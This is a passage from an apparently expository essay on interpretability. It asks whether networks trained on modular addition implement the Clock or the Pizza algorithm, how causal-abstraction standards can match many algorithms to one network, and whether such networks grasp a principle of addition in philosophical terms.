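A variable in an algorithm seldom corresponds to a particular group of neurons in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that is given two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier work had found no neurons that corresponded to these intermediate results, but a correspondence appeared after the space formed by a layer's activity was rotated. Researchers therefore usually allow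 some transformation of the network's state before they look for the variables. The weak point of this standard has turned out to be deciding how much transformation to allow.

### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This is addition modulo 2, the smallest case of the task studied in this literature. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

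They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, they found about 536 ways per circuit to label every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activity. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

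The two searches together produced more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates.

These totals overstate the number of different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible when they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four input pairs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has far fewer chances to fail than it would with a larger modulus. The researchers found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they didn't search for interpretations there. The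 XOR experiment still shows that passing a causal test perfectly doesn't rule out a rival algorithm, since both candidates passed in the same network.

Méloux and colleagues consider two responses. One is to accept several explanations as long as each helps to predict or control the network, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The other is to require more of an explanation, such as accounting for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because the choice could depend on a difference of one neuron.

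### Any algorithm in any network

A more basic problem is that if any reversible transformation of a network's internal states is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* under some further assumptions, chiefly that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, that some state of each layer can produce each output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the result holds because a state that identifies the input contains everything needed to calculate any variable, and an unrestricted transformation can do the calculation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made similar objections to early philosophical accounts of what it takes for a physical object to compute.

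Sutter and colleagues then tested this on the task of comparing two pairs. They measured how often the network's output after an intervention agreed with the algorithm's. When they allowed only rotations and similar linear maps, agreement fell sharply in the network's third layer. With a flexible non-linear map, itself a neural network, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 per cent even in an untrained network with random weights.

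They found the same with language models completing sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. A non-linear map matched a simple algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size, and to small trained models that couldn't do the task. Since an untrained model has no method for choosing the right name, the map must have supplied that method.

In the experiments, one algorithm for the pairs task, which copied the first object and did everything else in a single step, stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that weren't powerful enough. Agreement was also low when they fitted a map to sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find one that works beyond the examples used to fit it.

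### How much freedom should the mapping have?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some transformation can match to it. But they deny that all these algorithms explain the network, because a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs or after further training, and a contrived mapping does not. For example, if a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures match by comparing each pair, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the pictures.

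This reply is weaker for modular addition, because the p² pairs in the table are the only possible inputs. But researchers can still fit a mapping on some pairs and test it on the rest, or ask which account better predicts how a network will learn a related task such as subtraction.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think a network stores information linearly. They say that researchers otherwise have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and that they know of no principled way to do so.

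For the Clock and the Pizza, this choice changes the answer. No weighted sum of the midpoint's coordinates gives a wave in a + b. With linear maps only, a Pizza therefore doesn't contain the Clock's central quantity at the entrance to the ReLU layer. After the ReLUs it does, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. A non-linear map could double the midpoint's angle before the ReLUs and record separately which side of the centre it came from, and the Pizza would then count as a Clock from the start. The reverse doesn't hold. A state that contains only the point for a + b has lost the difference between a and b, so no map can recover the midpoint from it. (Such a state also breaks the theorem's assumption that different inputs stay distinct.)

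Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to compare algorithms without first describing them. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether a network's internal activity resembles that of its own variants more than it resembles the other network's. A score of 1 means this comparison can't distinguish the two networks, and 0 means it always can.

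Sun and Toneva tried the method on six hand-built transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting program with a counting program averaged 0.01. Sun and Toneva suggest that the score could measure degrees of similarity, which might suit the Clock and the Pizza better than a yes-or-no answer. But they measure resemblance by how well a linear map turns one network's activity into the other's, and they define an interpretation only relative to a chosen level of detail. The method therefore still depends on the two choices on which the other standards differ.

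### Four standards applied

The table applies four standards, first to the Clock and the Pizza as formulas and then to the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues took as examples of them. The first standard is Pylyshyn's weak equivalence. The third is close to both his strong equivalence and causal abstraction with linear maps. The fourth is McCracken and colleagues' approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

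| Do they share the same… | Clock and Pizza as formulas | Models B and A |
|---|---|---|
| answers? | Yes, with an odd modulus | Yes |
| logits? | No, only the Pizza's depend on a − b | No |
| intermediate quantities? | No, one uses the point for a + b and the other the midpoint | Nearly, since both form a disc |
| template? | Yes | Yes |

All the standards give the same answer about the formulas except the two at the extremes, which almost any pair of successful networks would meet. The standards differ most on the trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rely on the disc these networks share, while Zhong and colleagues rely on the differences in their logits.

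Logits and intermediate quantities can also disagree in the opposite direction, so comparing one can't replace comparing the other. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the main waves followed the Pizza, but the complete logits looked more like the Clock's.

Whether two computations count as the same algorithm depends on the purpose, as Blass and colleagues argue. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong when only one circle is left requires knowing how its logits depend on a − b, so Models A and B count as different for this purpose. They count as the same when estimating how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus, because the template is enough for that.

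## Which principle, if any, does each network grasp?

A device can add correctly without understanding anything, as a pocket calculator presumably does. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a network trained on modular addition does understand the principle behind the sums. They rely on Nanda and colleagues' account of the Clock and don't discuss the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later concluded that the Clock doesn't arise in practice, so it matters whether the argument also applies to the Pizza.

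### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the view, shared by many philosophers, that understanding consists in grasping connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and match each to something researchers can find inside a network. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. For example, the language model Claude 3 Sonnet has an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, so whoever has it can stop relying on remembered cases and handle new ones.

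Beckmann and Queloz's most detailed example of principled understanding is modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' transformer first memorised its training sums, then replaced them with a compact circuit that also solves sums outside the training set. Beckmann and Queloz say the circuit places numbers on a circle, which makes the wrap-around automatic, and combines several circles to single out one answer. They conclude that it "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding" in contemporary philosophy. In their view, the circuit contains true explanatory connections that unify many facts and let the network compress what it had memorised and generalise.

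### The conditions applied to both algorithms

An explanation has to connect the facts it covers. On a clock face, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. In the Clock, this is because turning by 240 and then 180 degrees ends in the same place as turning by 30 degrees twice. In the Pizza, it is because the midpoints of the two pairs lie on one line through the centre. This is a version of a familiar fact about the ordinary number line, where the midpoint of two numbers is their average and twice the average is their sum. The Pizza does the same with directions. Two directions have two possible averages, half a turn apart, but doubling either one gives the same sum.

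The truth condition is harder to apply. Beckmann and Queloz say the circuit meets it because the angle-addition identities are true, but the Pizza's identities about midpoints are equally true, and the networks only approximate both sets. Beckmann and Queloz also write that the network can encode the identities' multiplications directly in its weights, but a weighted sum can't multiply one input by another. Nanda and colleagues' transformer computed these products approximately, and the Pizza's ReLUs double an angle approximately. Both networks might have understanding if close approximations are enough, but neither does if understanding must rest on exact truths.

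Both algorithms also unify the table, since each applies one formula to every pair. The Clock's formula gives every right answer the same score, while the Pizza's gives right answers lower scores the closer the two numbers are to being opposite each other on a circle. Model A therefore needed its other circles to cover the pairs that one circle handled badly. A Clock also needs several circles, to score right answers far enough above wrong ones, so the Pizza unifies the table only somewhat less well.

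Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a rival account of understanding that makes compression precise. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, L(D | H) the number needed to state whatever the hypothesis leaves open, and L(D) the number needed to list the data outright. Listing all 3,481 answers modulo 59 takes about 20,500 bits. The Clock and the Pizza each need only a short formula and a few frequencies.

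However, this compares descriptions of the networks, not the networks themselves. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has 65,536 weights leading into its 512 neurons, five times the number of entries in the table it learned. The number of neurons in use isn't a good measure of compression either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that the same periodic computation was concentrated in some networks and spread over nearly all the neurons in others. The networks count as compressed only because their many weights follow a short formula, and this is about as true of the Pizza as of the Clock.

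Generalisation doesn't distinguish the two algorithms either. Nanda and colleagues' transformer got nearly 9,000 unseen sums right, and Model A got about 700. Beckmann and Queloz add that the circuit meets several criteria for justification, partly because weight decay makes training favour simplicity. The argument from weight decay is weaker, since Gromov's networks grokked without it.

The argument therefore still holds if the networks use the Pizza algorithm, although Beckmann and Queloz don't extend it that way. But if two different algorithms meet the conditions, meeting them can't show which principle a network has grasped.

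### Four candidate principles

Many rules can fit the same behaviour. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. Its behaviour might fit both a rule about pointed and floppy ears and a rule about slit and round pupils. Likewise, every correct description of addition fits a network that adds correctly. To credit the network with one principle rather than another, we have to look at how it fails and how its output changes when we alter its internals.

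The table lists three principles suggested by the accounts of these networks, along with the possibility that a network grasps none. "Combined state" means the network's point on one circle after it combines the two inputs. The predictions are inferred from the formulas and do not come from the original papers.

| Candidate principle | Mistakes with too few circles | Effect of turning the combined state by 180 degrees |
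|---|---|---|
| Adding a number means turning by its angle | Numbers close to the right answer on the remaining circles, whatever a − b is | The answer moves to the opposite side of the circle |
| The sum is twice the average | The same numbers, mostly when a and b are nearly opposite | None |
| The answer is the one number in every selected block | Other numbers that the remaining blocks share | Depends on how the network selects the blocks |
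| None: the network has only fitted a periodic curve | No particular pattern | No particular effect |

For 8 + 6 on a clock face, the Clock's combined state is at 60 degrees, the position of 2. Turning it by 180 degrees moves it to 240, the position of 8, so the answer changes. The Pizza's combined state is at 210 degrees, midway between the positions of 8 and 6. Turning it by 180 degrees moves it to 30, which doubles to 60, so the answer is still 2.

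Wu and colleagues also tested a related change on networks that add modulo 53. Reversing the signs of both inputs, which turns each input by 180 degrees on every circle, did not reduce accuracy, while reversing only the first reduced it to zero. The rotation principle predicts both results, because two half turns make a full turn and one does not. But the averaging principle predicts them too. Reversing both inputs reverses the midpoint, which doesn't affect the doubled angle, and reversing one input turns the midpoint's direction by 90 degrees, which doubles to 180. The experiment is evidence that the networks use the geometry of circles, but it can't distinguish between the two principles. That would require reversing the state after the network has combined the inputs.

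The averaging principle has the clearest support in a single network, Model A. When it had only one circle, Model A failed on nearly opposite pairs, as this principle predicts and the rotation principle does not. The rotation principle fits best where the logits don't depend on a − b, as in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' concatenating networks. These networks also don't average the positions of a and b, which stay separate until they reach the neurons. Model B is harder to classify because its first neurons receive something very close to a midpoint, yet it doesn't fail where relying on a midpoint should make it fail.

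The block principle, from McCracken and colleagues, describes how a network combines its circles, not what it does on each one, so a network could follow it together with either of the first two principles. It makes much the same predictions about mistakes as adding up waves does. In the earlier example modulo 59, where the right answer was 11, the runs on the circles of frequencies 17 and 3 had 11, 32 and 49 in common. If only those two circles remain, any mistakes should be 32 or 49 under the block principle. If one instead adds the two circles' scores, 11 gets 2, both 32 and 49 get 1.86, and no other number gets more than 1.5.

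With a composite modulus, a block can be an exact coset whose members all get the same score, and then the block principle is literally true of the network. With a prime modulus, the scores decline gradually on either side of the right answer, so there is no boundary around a block. Whether only one number belongs to every block then depends on how long the researcher makes the blocks. It would be more accurate to say that the right answer scores close to the top on every circle.

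Fitting a curve, the last possibility, doesn't rule out the other three. Freeborn points out that ReLU networks are curve fitters, since they build their outputs from many flat pieces. He and colleagues describe their trained network as approximating an indicator function, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. But the Clock's formula is also a periodic curve, so finding a periodic curve can't show that a network has no principle. Whether it has one depends on whether the curve's shape reflects the structure of addition or only the training examples.

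Freeborn illustrates this difference with the orbit of Mars. One system learned the planet's position in the sky directly as a function of time, from Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations. Another had to derive the position from an elliptical orbit with a few adjustable numbers. Both fitted the observations, but only the second gave the orbit's eccentricity, estimated at 0.096 (the modern value is 0.093). The addition networks resemble the second system, because a few waves in a + b reproduce most of their scores. They had less help, though, because Freeborn built the ellipse into that system and nobody built a circle into the addition networks.

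### A complete table gives the same answers

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent only because it looks up every response in an enormous table. Such a table would be impossibly large for ordinary conversation, but one for addition modulo 59 would have only 3,481 answers and fit on a few sheets of paper. It would match a perfect network on every possible input.

Success on unseen pairs shows that a network hasn't just stored its training examples. The essay *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* notes that N numbers allow N to the power N² possible tables. Even after Model A's training pairs had fixed four-fifths of its table, the number of ways to fill in the rest had more than 1,200 digits, so the model could not have completed it correctly by luck. But this evidence concerns how the network reached its answers during training. If someone copied the finished answers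 into a lookup table, the table would give the right answer for every pair without using any rule.

The difference doesn't always show in the network's scores either. Freeborn trained a two-layer transformer on 60 per cent of the pairs modulo 113. For each possible answer, he arranged the network's scores in a grid with one entry per pair and rewrote the grid as a sum of waves. The waves were concentrated in a small part of the possible range. He takes this as strong evidence that the network had internalised a model of modular addition.

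This is good evidence against a partly filled table, whose gaps would spread its strength over many waves, but weaker evidence against a complete one. In a complete table, the entries for the answer 2 are 1 wherever a + b = 2 and 0 everywhere else. That pattern depends only on a + b, so it contains just 113 of the 12,769 possible waves. A complete table would therefore also look concentrated, but it would contain all the frequencies at equal strength, while Nanda and colleagues' transformer relied on five.

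Even this difference disappears in some networks. The ideal network in Morwani and colleagues' theorem uses every frequency equally and gives all wrong answers the same score, exactly as a lookup table could. To tell such a network from a lookup table, one has to look at its neurons. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that inputs and outputs alone are insufficient evidence of the mechanism between them, and that researchers need to intervene on a system's parts. Deleting one frequency from a network affects sums across the whole addition table, whereas deleting a lookup table's entry for 8 + 6 affects only that sum.

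So the finite domain means that perfect accuracy adds little to Beckmann and Queloz's case, but it isn't an objection as long as they base their claim on the circuit, as they mostly do.

### One modulus and no other

The principle that adding means turning holds for every modulus, but a trained network contains only one case of it. Someone who understands clock arithmetic can switch from a 12-hour clock to a 24-hour one, but the network can't switch to another modulus. It has one input for each of the p numbers and one output for each of the p answers, and training has fixed the spacing of the numbers on each circle at multiples of 1/p of a turn.

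*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) offers a general framework for deciding which abilities a finding about a system supports, and applies it to Beckmann and Queloz's examples among others. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied shuffles.) The framework suggests why being limited to one modulus needn't count against what the network can do. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so that both can find every route, including routes nobody has asked for before. If both then received reports about a new environment, one might draw a new map while the other kept using the old one. No test on the original map could have revealed this difference, because using a map and making one are separate abilities.

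Applied to modular addition, Wu's argument supports the claim that the network has a working computation that covers sums that weren't in its training data, within its fixed domain. It doesn't support the further claim that the trained network could work out a different operation from a few examples. Wu also warns against confusing the trained network with the training process. How the circuit formed is evidence about what training can produce, not about what the finished network can still learn.

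Beckmann and Queloz accept this limit. They say the network has crystallized understanding, which training fixes in place, and contrast this with fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new principle while solving a problem. Wu agrees with this classification, so the framework makes their claim more precise without disputing it.

### Numbers or an abstract group

It's also unclear whether the network's principle is about numbers. The inputs are arbitrary symbols, and nothing in a one-hot vector marks 8 as larger than 7. If the 59 numbers in the training data were replaced with 59 animals, training would go exactly as before, and the network would learn which animal results from combining two others.

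*Why Do You Grok?* proves that, early in training, a model that treats all labels alike cannot get most sums right unless it has seen at least a fixed share of all possible pairs. The labels carry no information about the order of the numbers, so the model can learn that order only from the sums.

Some relabellings don't even affect the finished network's accuracy. If we multiply every number by 7 modulo 59, the sums remain correct, because 7a + 7b = 7(a + b). The same holds for every multiplier from 1 to 58. Nothing in the addition table therefore sets 1 apart from any other number except 0. A child who learns to count, however, starts from 1 and reaches the other numbers by repeatedly adding 1.

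Relabelling can even turn addition into a different operation. Discrete logarithms, as described earlier, match multiplication modulo 113 (leaving out 0) with addition modulo 112. A network that adds modulo 112 would therefore multiply modulo 113 if someone relabelled its inputs and outputs and left its weights unchanged. So the weights alone don't determine which operation the network represents.

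Freeborn replies that understanding belongs to the network together with its bridge principles, the fixed conventions that link its inputs and outputs to the things they stand for, rather than to the network alone. The whole system adds or multiplies depending on the labels. He also counts relabelling as a possible test of understanding, since a system that tracks real structure should still succeed when irrelevant details change. But he concedes that much depends on the conventions here, and that nothing in the experiment suggests "a general grasp of arithmetic".

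*Machine understanding* (2026) recommends treating understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and specifying both. If the target is the cyclic group with p members, relabelling is harmless because the group has no preferred labels. If the target is numbers, the network lacks most of what people know about them, such as which of two numbers is larger and how to count objects. Beckmann and Queloz's phrase "the principle underlying all the facts of modular addition" is therefore defensible if the target is the group, but too strong if the target is numbers.

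### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a more radical doubt about whether anything can fix which rule someone follows. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57 and now have to add 68 and 57. You answer 125. But everything you have done so far also fits another operation, quus:

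x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

A sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant plus all along, and not quus. Your past answers can't, because they fit both.

A version of Kripke's deviant rule for modular addition would agree with addition on Model A's training pairs and give 5 for all the others. The training pairs alone don't rule this out, but testing the model on the remaining 700 or so does. No pairs are then left on which a deviant rule could differ from addition, which removes Kripke's problem within the table. This full test is possible because the domain is small, which is also why a lookup table was possible.

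The problem returns for numbers outside the table. The correct answer to 68 + 57 modulo 59 is 7, since 125 is 118 plus 7. But the network has no input for 68, so nothing about it determines whether it would answer 7 or 5. It follows a rule for 59 symbols, which we extend to all whole numbers.

We can also use the circuit to answer the sceptic without testing every pair. Changing a single entry in the table adds a little of every possible wave, so a network with such an exception would need more than its few waves in a + b. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except those waves from their transformer's output, its loss fell, so its right answers didn't depend on a list of special cases. This use of their result goes beyond their paper. It works equally well for the Pizza, with its own formula in place of the Clock's.

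Barman and colleagues would not accept this as a complete answer. They object that even if we say a speaker or a model has a disposition to add, we can still ask how we know the disposition is to plus and not to quus. The sceptic could likewise ask why the network's waves count as computing addition and not some other operation that has given the same results so far. The worry is also practical for ordinary addition, where numbers can always get longer. Their trained models were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones.

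He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, think that a finite mechanism can answer Kripke. They distinguish two kinds of information a learner might use. A coordinate, such as a position or a count, keeps taking new values as the problem grows. A coincidence, such as whether two symbols are the same, has the same few possible values at every size. They prove that for any learner that relies on a coordinate, there is another that matches it on every training example but differs on some longer one. A learner that uses only coincidences and a fixed set of symbols and states encounters only finitely many kinds of situation, so enough examples determine its rule for every size its memory can hold. For example, in a procedure for adding binary numbers, every kind of situation has occurred by size nine.

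The modular networks fail this standard as soon as the modulus changes, because each additional number is a symbol that did not appear in their training. He and Wu's theorem also assumes that the learner is a machine of the right kind, and Kripke's sceptic could question that assumption too.

*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) approaches this question through symmetry, but for functions on lists. Modular addition also has symmetries. For example, adding one to a and subtracting one from b leaves the sum unchanged, and a table with an arbitrary exception would break this pattern. In the Clock's formula, this shift also leaves every score unchanged. The Pizza's formula still gives the same answer, but its scores change because they depend on a − b. If grasping addition means treating all pairs with the same sum alike, the Clock grasps it more fully than the Pizza does.

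Kripke himself answers that a community determines what counts as following the rule by correcting its members. Barman and colleagues object that a model is tested only against a benchmark, which records past judgments about a fixed set of cases. This objection is weaker for addition modulo 59, because the benchmark can include every possible case. The community still has to decide that the symbols stand for numbers and that the operation is addition.

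### Following a procedure and knowing why it works

A network that runs the Clock or the Pizza might use a method without grasping why it works, much as many children carry digits in column addition long before they know why carrying works. The network uses the fact that angles add, but no part of it is known to represent why that fact holds or why rotation gives the right remainder.

This is a serious objection because Beckmann and Queloz say the circuit meets the conditions for *explanatory* understanding. On the accounts they draw on, a person who understands why something is so can usually do more than get the right answer. Alison Hills, for example, treats such understanding as a form of cognitive control, a cluster of abilities that show mastery of how a fact relates to the reasons for it. The circuit can compute what the sum would be if a were different, but it can't work out what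 would happen if the modulus were different, or why a method that works for addition wouldn't work for some other table.

Beckmann and Queloz consider a similar criticism, that language models have only "program templates" or "procedural knowledge". They reply that a procedure can itself represent a grasp of structure, and that this is enough for one form of understanding. The reply works best when the procedure's steps match the structure of the task, as when turning twice corresponds to adding two numbers. A lookup table is also a procedure, but its steps don't match the structure of addition.

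In a later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) examine the common idea that someone who can't explain a thing doesn't understand it. They argue that this is a reasonable inference about people, because people's abilities to explain, predict and apply something tend to go together. In language models these abilities can rest on separate mechanisms, so a failure to explain is poor evidence that a model lacks understanding in other respects. The addition networks are an extreme case, since they output only numbers and couldn't explain their answers no matter what they understood.

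This reply removes an argument against understanding but doesn't provide one in favour. For that, the later paper relies on what it calls sound circuitry. A circuit is sound to the degree that its internal states correspond non-accidentally to the relevant parts and relations of the task, and that its steps use this correspondence to reach correct results over a specified range of cases. Both the Clock and the Pizza are sound in this sense over the complete table. On a single circle, the Pizza is sound over a smaller range, because nearly opposite pairs produce only a weak signal.

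Soundness is a more modest standard than explanatory understanding. We can use it to judge when to trust a circuit, but a sound circuit need not represent why it works. Freeborn similarly credits the addition network with structural understanding, which requires an internal model that preserves the relevant relations in its target. He distinguishes this from reductive understanding, which derives a regularity from something more basic and which he thinks deep learning systems rarely achieve. He also compares much human understanding to catching a ball, which even a physicist does without solving Newton's equations, though the physicist could later explain the ball's path. In this comparison, the addition networks can add but have no way to explain why their method works.

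## Must grasping a principle be tied to one algorithm?

The Clock and the Pizza meet Beckmann and Queloz's conditions for understanding about equally well, although they combine the two inputs differently. Whether both grasp modular addition therefore depends on how closely grasp is tied to method. There are at least four views on this. On the mirroring view, a network grasps a principle only if its algorithm has the same structure as the principle. On the any-method view, any algorithm that generalises is enough. On the common-core view, grasp lies in what the successful algorithms share. On the graded view, grasp comes in degrees. Only the graded view has a clear defender, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who wrote about people, not networks. The other three are reconstructions from arguments that philosophers and researchers made for other purposes.

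### A method with the structure of addition

Addition has more structure than a list of answers because one can add a third number to a sum, and the placement of brackets doesn't matter. The Clock's turns behave the same way. After adding 8 and 6 on a clock face, the Clock is at 2 on the same circle, and a further turn of 90 degrees would add 3.

The Pizza's averaging step lacks this property. The average of 0 and 0 is 0, and averaging that with 8 gives 4. But averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 8 gives 2, so the placement of brackets changes the result. The Pizza has something that behaves like a sum only after it doubles the angle, and even then its vector for 8 + 6 is only 0.87 times as long as those for 8 and 6. In the Clock, the network's internal operation is a copy of the operation it computes, which is the best argument for the mirroring view.

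The difficulty for this view is that addition has more than one accurate description. Twice the average of two numbers is always their sum, and if that is the principle, the Pizza mirrors it and the Clock does not. A defender could reply that associativity, unlike averaging, is part of the definition of a group. But these networks only ever add two numbers, so nothing in their training or use depends on associativity. The view also has the awkward consequence that few or no trained networks grasp modular addition, however well they generalise, if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that the Clock doesn't arise in practice.

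### Any method that generalises

Philosophers of mind use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same mental state. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain can't be one particular kind of brain state, because an octopus can presumably feel pain with a very different brain from ours. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economic laws about money apply to coins, cheques and strings of shells, which have no relevant physical property in common. On the any-method view, people can likewise grasp addition through different methods. We credit a shopkeeper with knowing how to add whether they use an abacus or pencil and paper.

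Putnam's argument supports this view less than it might seem to. He compared the mind to a program that could run on different hardware, but Models A and B run on the same hardware and differ, if at all, in their programs. Fodor's argument is more useful here because it doesn't require the cases to share a program.

Beckmann and Queloz come close to the any-method view. They attribute principled understanding to a model that implements any "underlying algorithm or computational procedure" that gives correct outputs for a whole class of inputs, provided that it also connects and compresses the facts. This rules out a lookup table. Without a requirement like this, a complete table would count as grasping the principle under the any-method view.

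The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a different problem for multiple realisability. Jade is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so what a geologist learns from samples of one need not hold for the other. Grasp could be similar. With only one circle, a Pizza fails on nearly opposite numbers but an ideal Clock does not, so we can't learn how one will fail by studying the other. If "grasp" covers both, we can predict little from it beyond correct answers, which are already part of the view's definition of grasp.

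### What the methods share

The common-core view can explain why using either algorithm counts as grasping the principle while using a lookup table doesn't. Both algorithms place the numbers on circles and combine several circles, and a lookup table does neither. This view adapts claims by McCracken and colleagues and by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who wrote about algorithms, not grasp.

But a model can have the shared representation without using it for the task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found, for example, that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but doesn't add on that circle. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. Their internal representations were most alike on the problems where their reasoning failed. The paper's explanation is that hard problems spread the models' attention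 widely, which makes their internal states similar whatever strategies they have learned. A defender of the common-core view therefore has to show that the networks also use the shared part in the same way, which is what was originally in dispute for the Clock and the Pizza.

### Grasp in degrees

Wilkenfeld proposed that understanding is a matter of compression. Roughly, one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Beckmann and Queloz cite him when they argue that the modular addition circuit compresses the sums the network had memorised. A graded view of understanding in networks could combine compactness with robustness, meaning how well a network performs on new inputs and after damage.

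The view that grasp comes in degrees fits how these networks learn. Nanda and colleagues' transformer formed its general mechanism gradually, over thousands of passes through the training data, and its grasp could have grown along with the mechanism. If grasp were all or nothing, it would have had to begin at a particular pass, and no pass stands out.

However, the two measures can conflict. In the experiments with different learning rules, the network that spread its computation over more neurons survived damage better but took longer to learn subtraction. Compactness also has to be judged together with accuracy, because "always answer 0" is a very short rule that gets one sum in 59 right. The graded view includes no rule for weighing brevity, accuracy and resistance to damage against each other, so two people who accept it could still rank the same networks differently.

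### Three test cases

The table applies the four views to a Pizza network with several circles, a network that mixes Clock-like and Pizza-like parts, and a child who changes methods from one problem to the next.

| View | Pizza with several circles | Clock–Pizza mixture | Child who changes methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | Only if averaging counts as the principle | In part | Depends on the problem |
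| Any method | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the methods work on new problems |
| Common core | Yes | Yes | Unclear what the methods share |
| Graded | High, but only with all its circles | High | Increases as the child's methods improve |

Each of Model A's circles failed on some pairs of numbers, so the others had to compensate. Zhong and colleagues describe this as error correction, in which imperfect copies of an algorithm run in parallel. By their formula, with Model A's three main circles weighted equally, the right answer's score for the worst-placed pairs is 30 per cent of its score for two identical numbers. With a single circle, it is less than 3 per cent.

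Grasp must therefore belong to the whole network rather than to any one circle. On the graded view, the extra circles add little information, since specifying three of the 29 possible frequencies takes about 15 bits, compared with about 20,500 for the whole table.

Zhong and colleagues suspect that some of their networks are mixtures, using the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Describing such a network takes both formulas and one more bit per circle to specify which applies. The difference between Clock and Pizza, which is decisive on the mirroring view, therefore hardly affects how compact the description is. A mixture may also be more robust than a pure Pizza, because its Clock-like circles still give a clear signal when two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. A defender of the mirroring view would have to say that the network grasps addition on some circles but not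 on others, although every answer depends on all of them together.

For *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), the psychologist Robert Siegler asked children from kindergarten to second grade to solve addition problems and to explain after each one how they had done it. They described counting up from the larger number on 36 per cent of problems, recalling the answer on 35 per cent, counting from one on 8 per cent and breaking the problem into easier parts on 7 per cent. On the other 14 per cent they guessed or didn't answer. Earlier researchers had concluded that young children consistently count up from the larger number, because the average time to solve a problem rose with the size of the smaller number. Siegler's averages showed the same pattern, even though the children described a mix of methods.

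Individual children also vary in the methods they use. In an earlier study, Siegler and Jeff Shrager gave young children the same problems on two occasions, and about a third of the time a child solved a problem differently the second time.

A child who counts up to solve 9 + 3 but recalls the answer to 3 + 4 presumably grasps addition during both problems. Counting up reflects the structure of addition and recalling an answer doesn't, so defenders of the mirroring view would do better to attribute the grasp to the child's whole set of methods. Defenders of the common-core view have trouble identifying anything that all the methods share, apart from the answers. These children are good evidence that people can grasp a principle without relying on one fixed algorithm. They are weaker evidence about networks, because a child can often explain a method or check one against another, and the small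 networks can't.

Siegler's result is also a warning for interpretability research that an average over many problems can fit one algorithm well even when the solver uses several. Similarly, the complete logits of Yip and colleagues' main network fitted the Clock's formula even though the network's main waves followed the Pizza's.

### How language models add

Ordinary addition by language models is the hardest case. They learned to add as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers disagree about whether they learned an algorithm at all.

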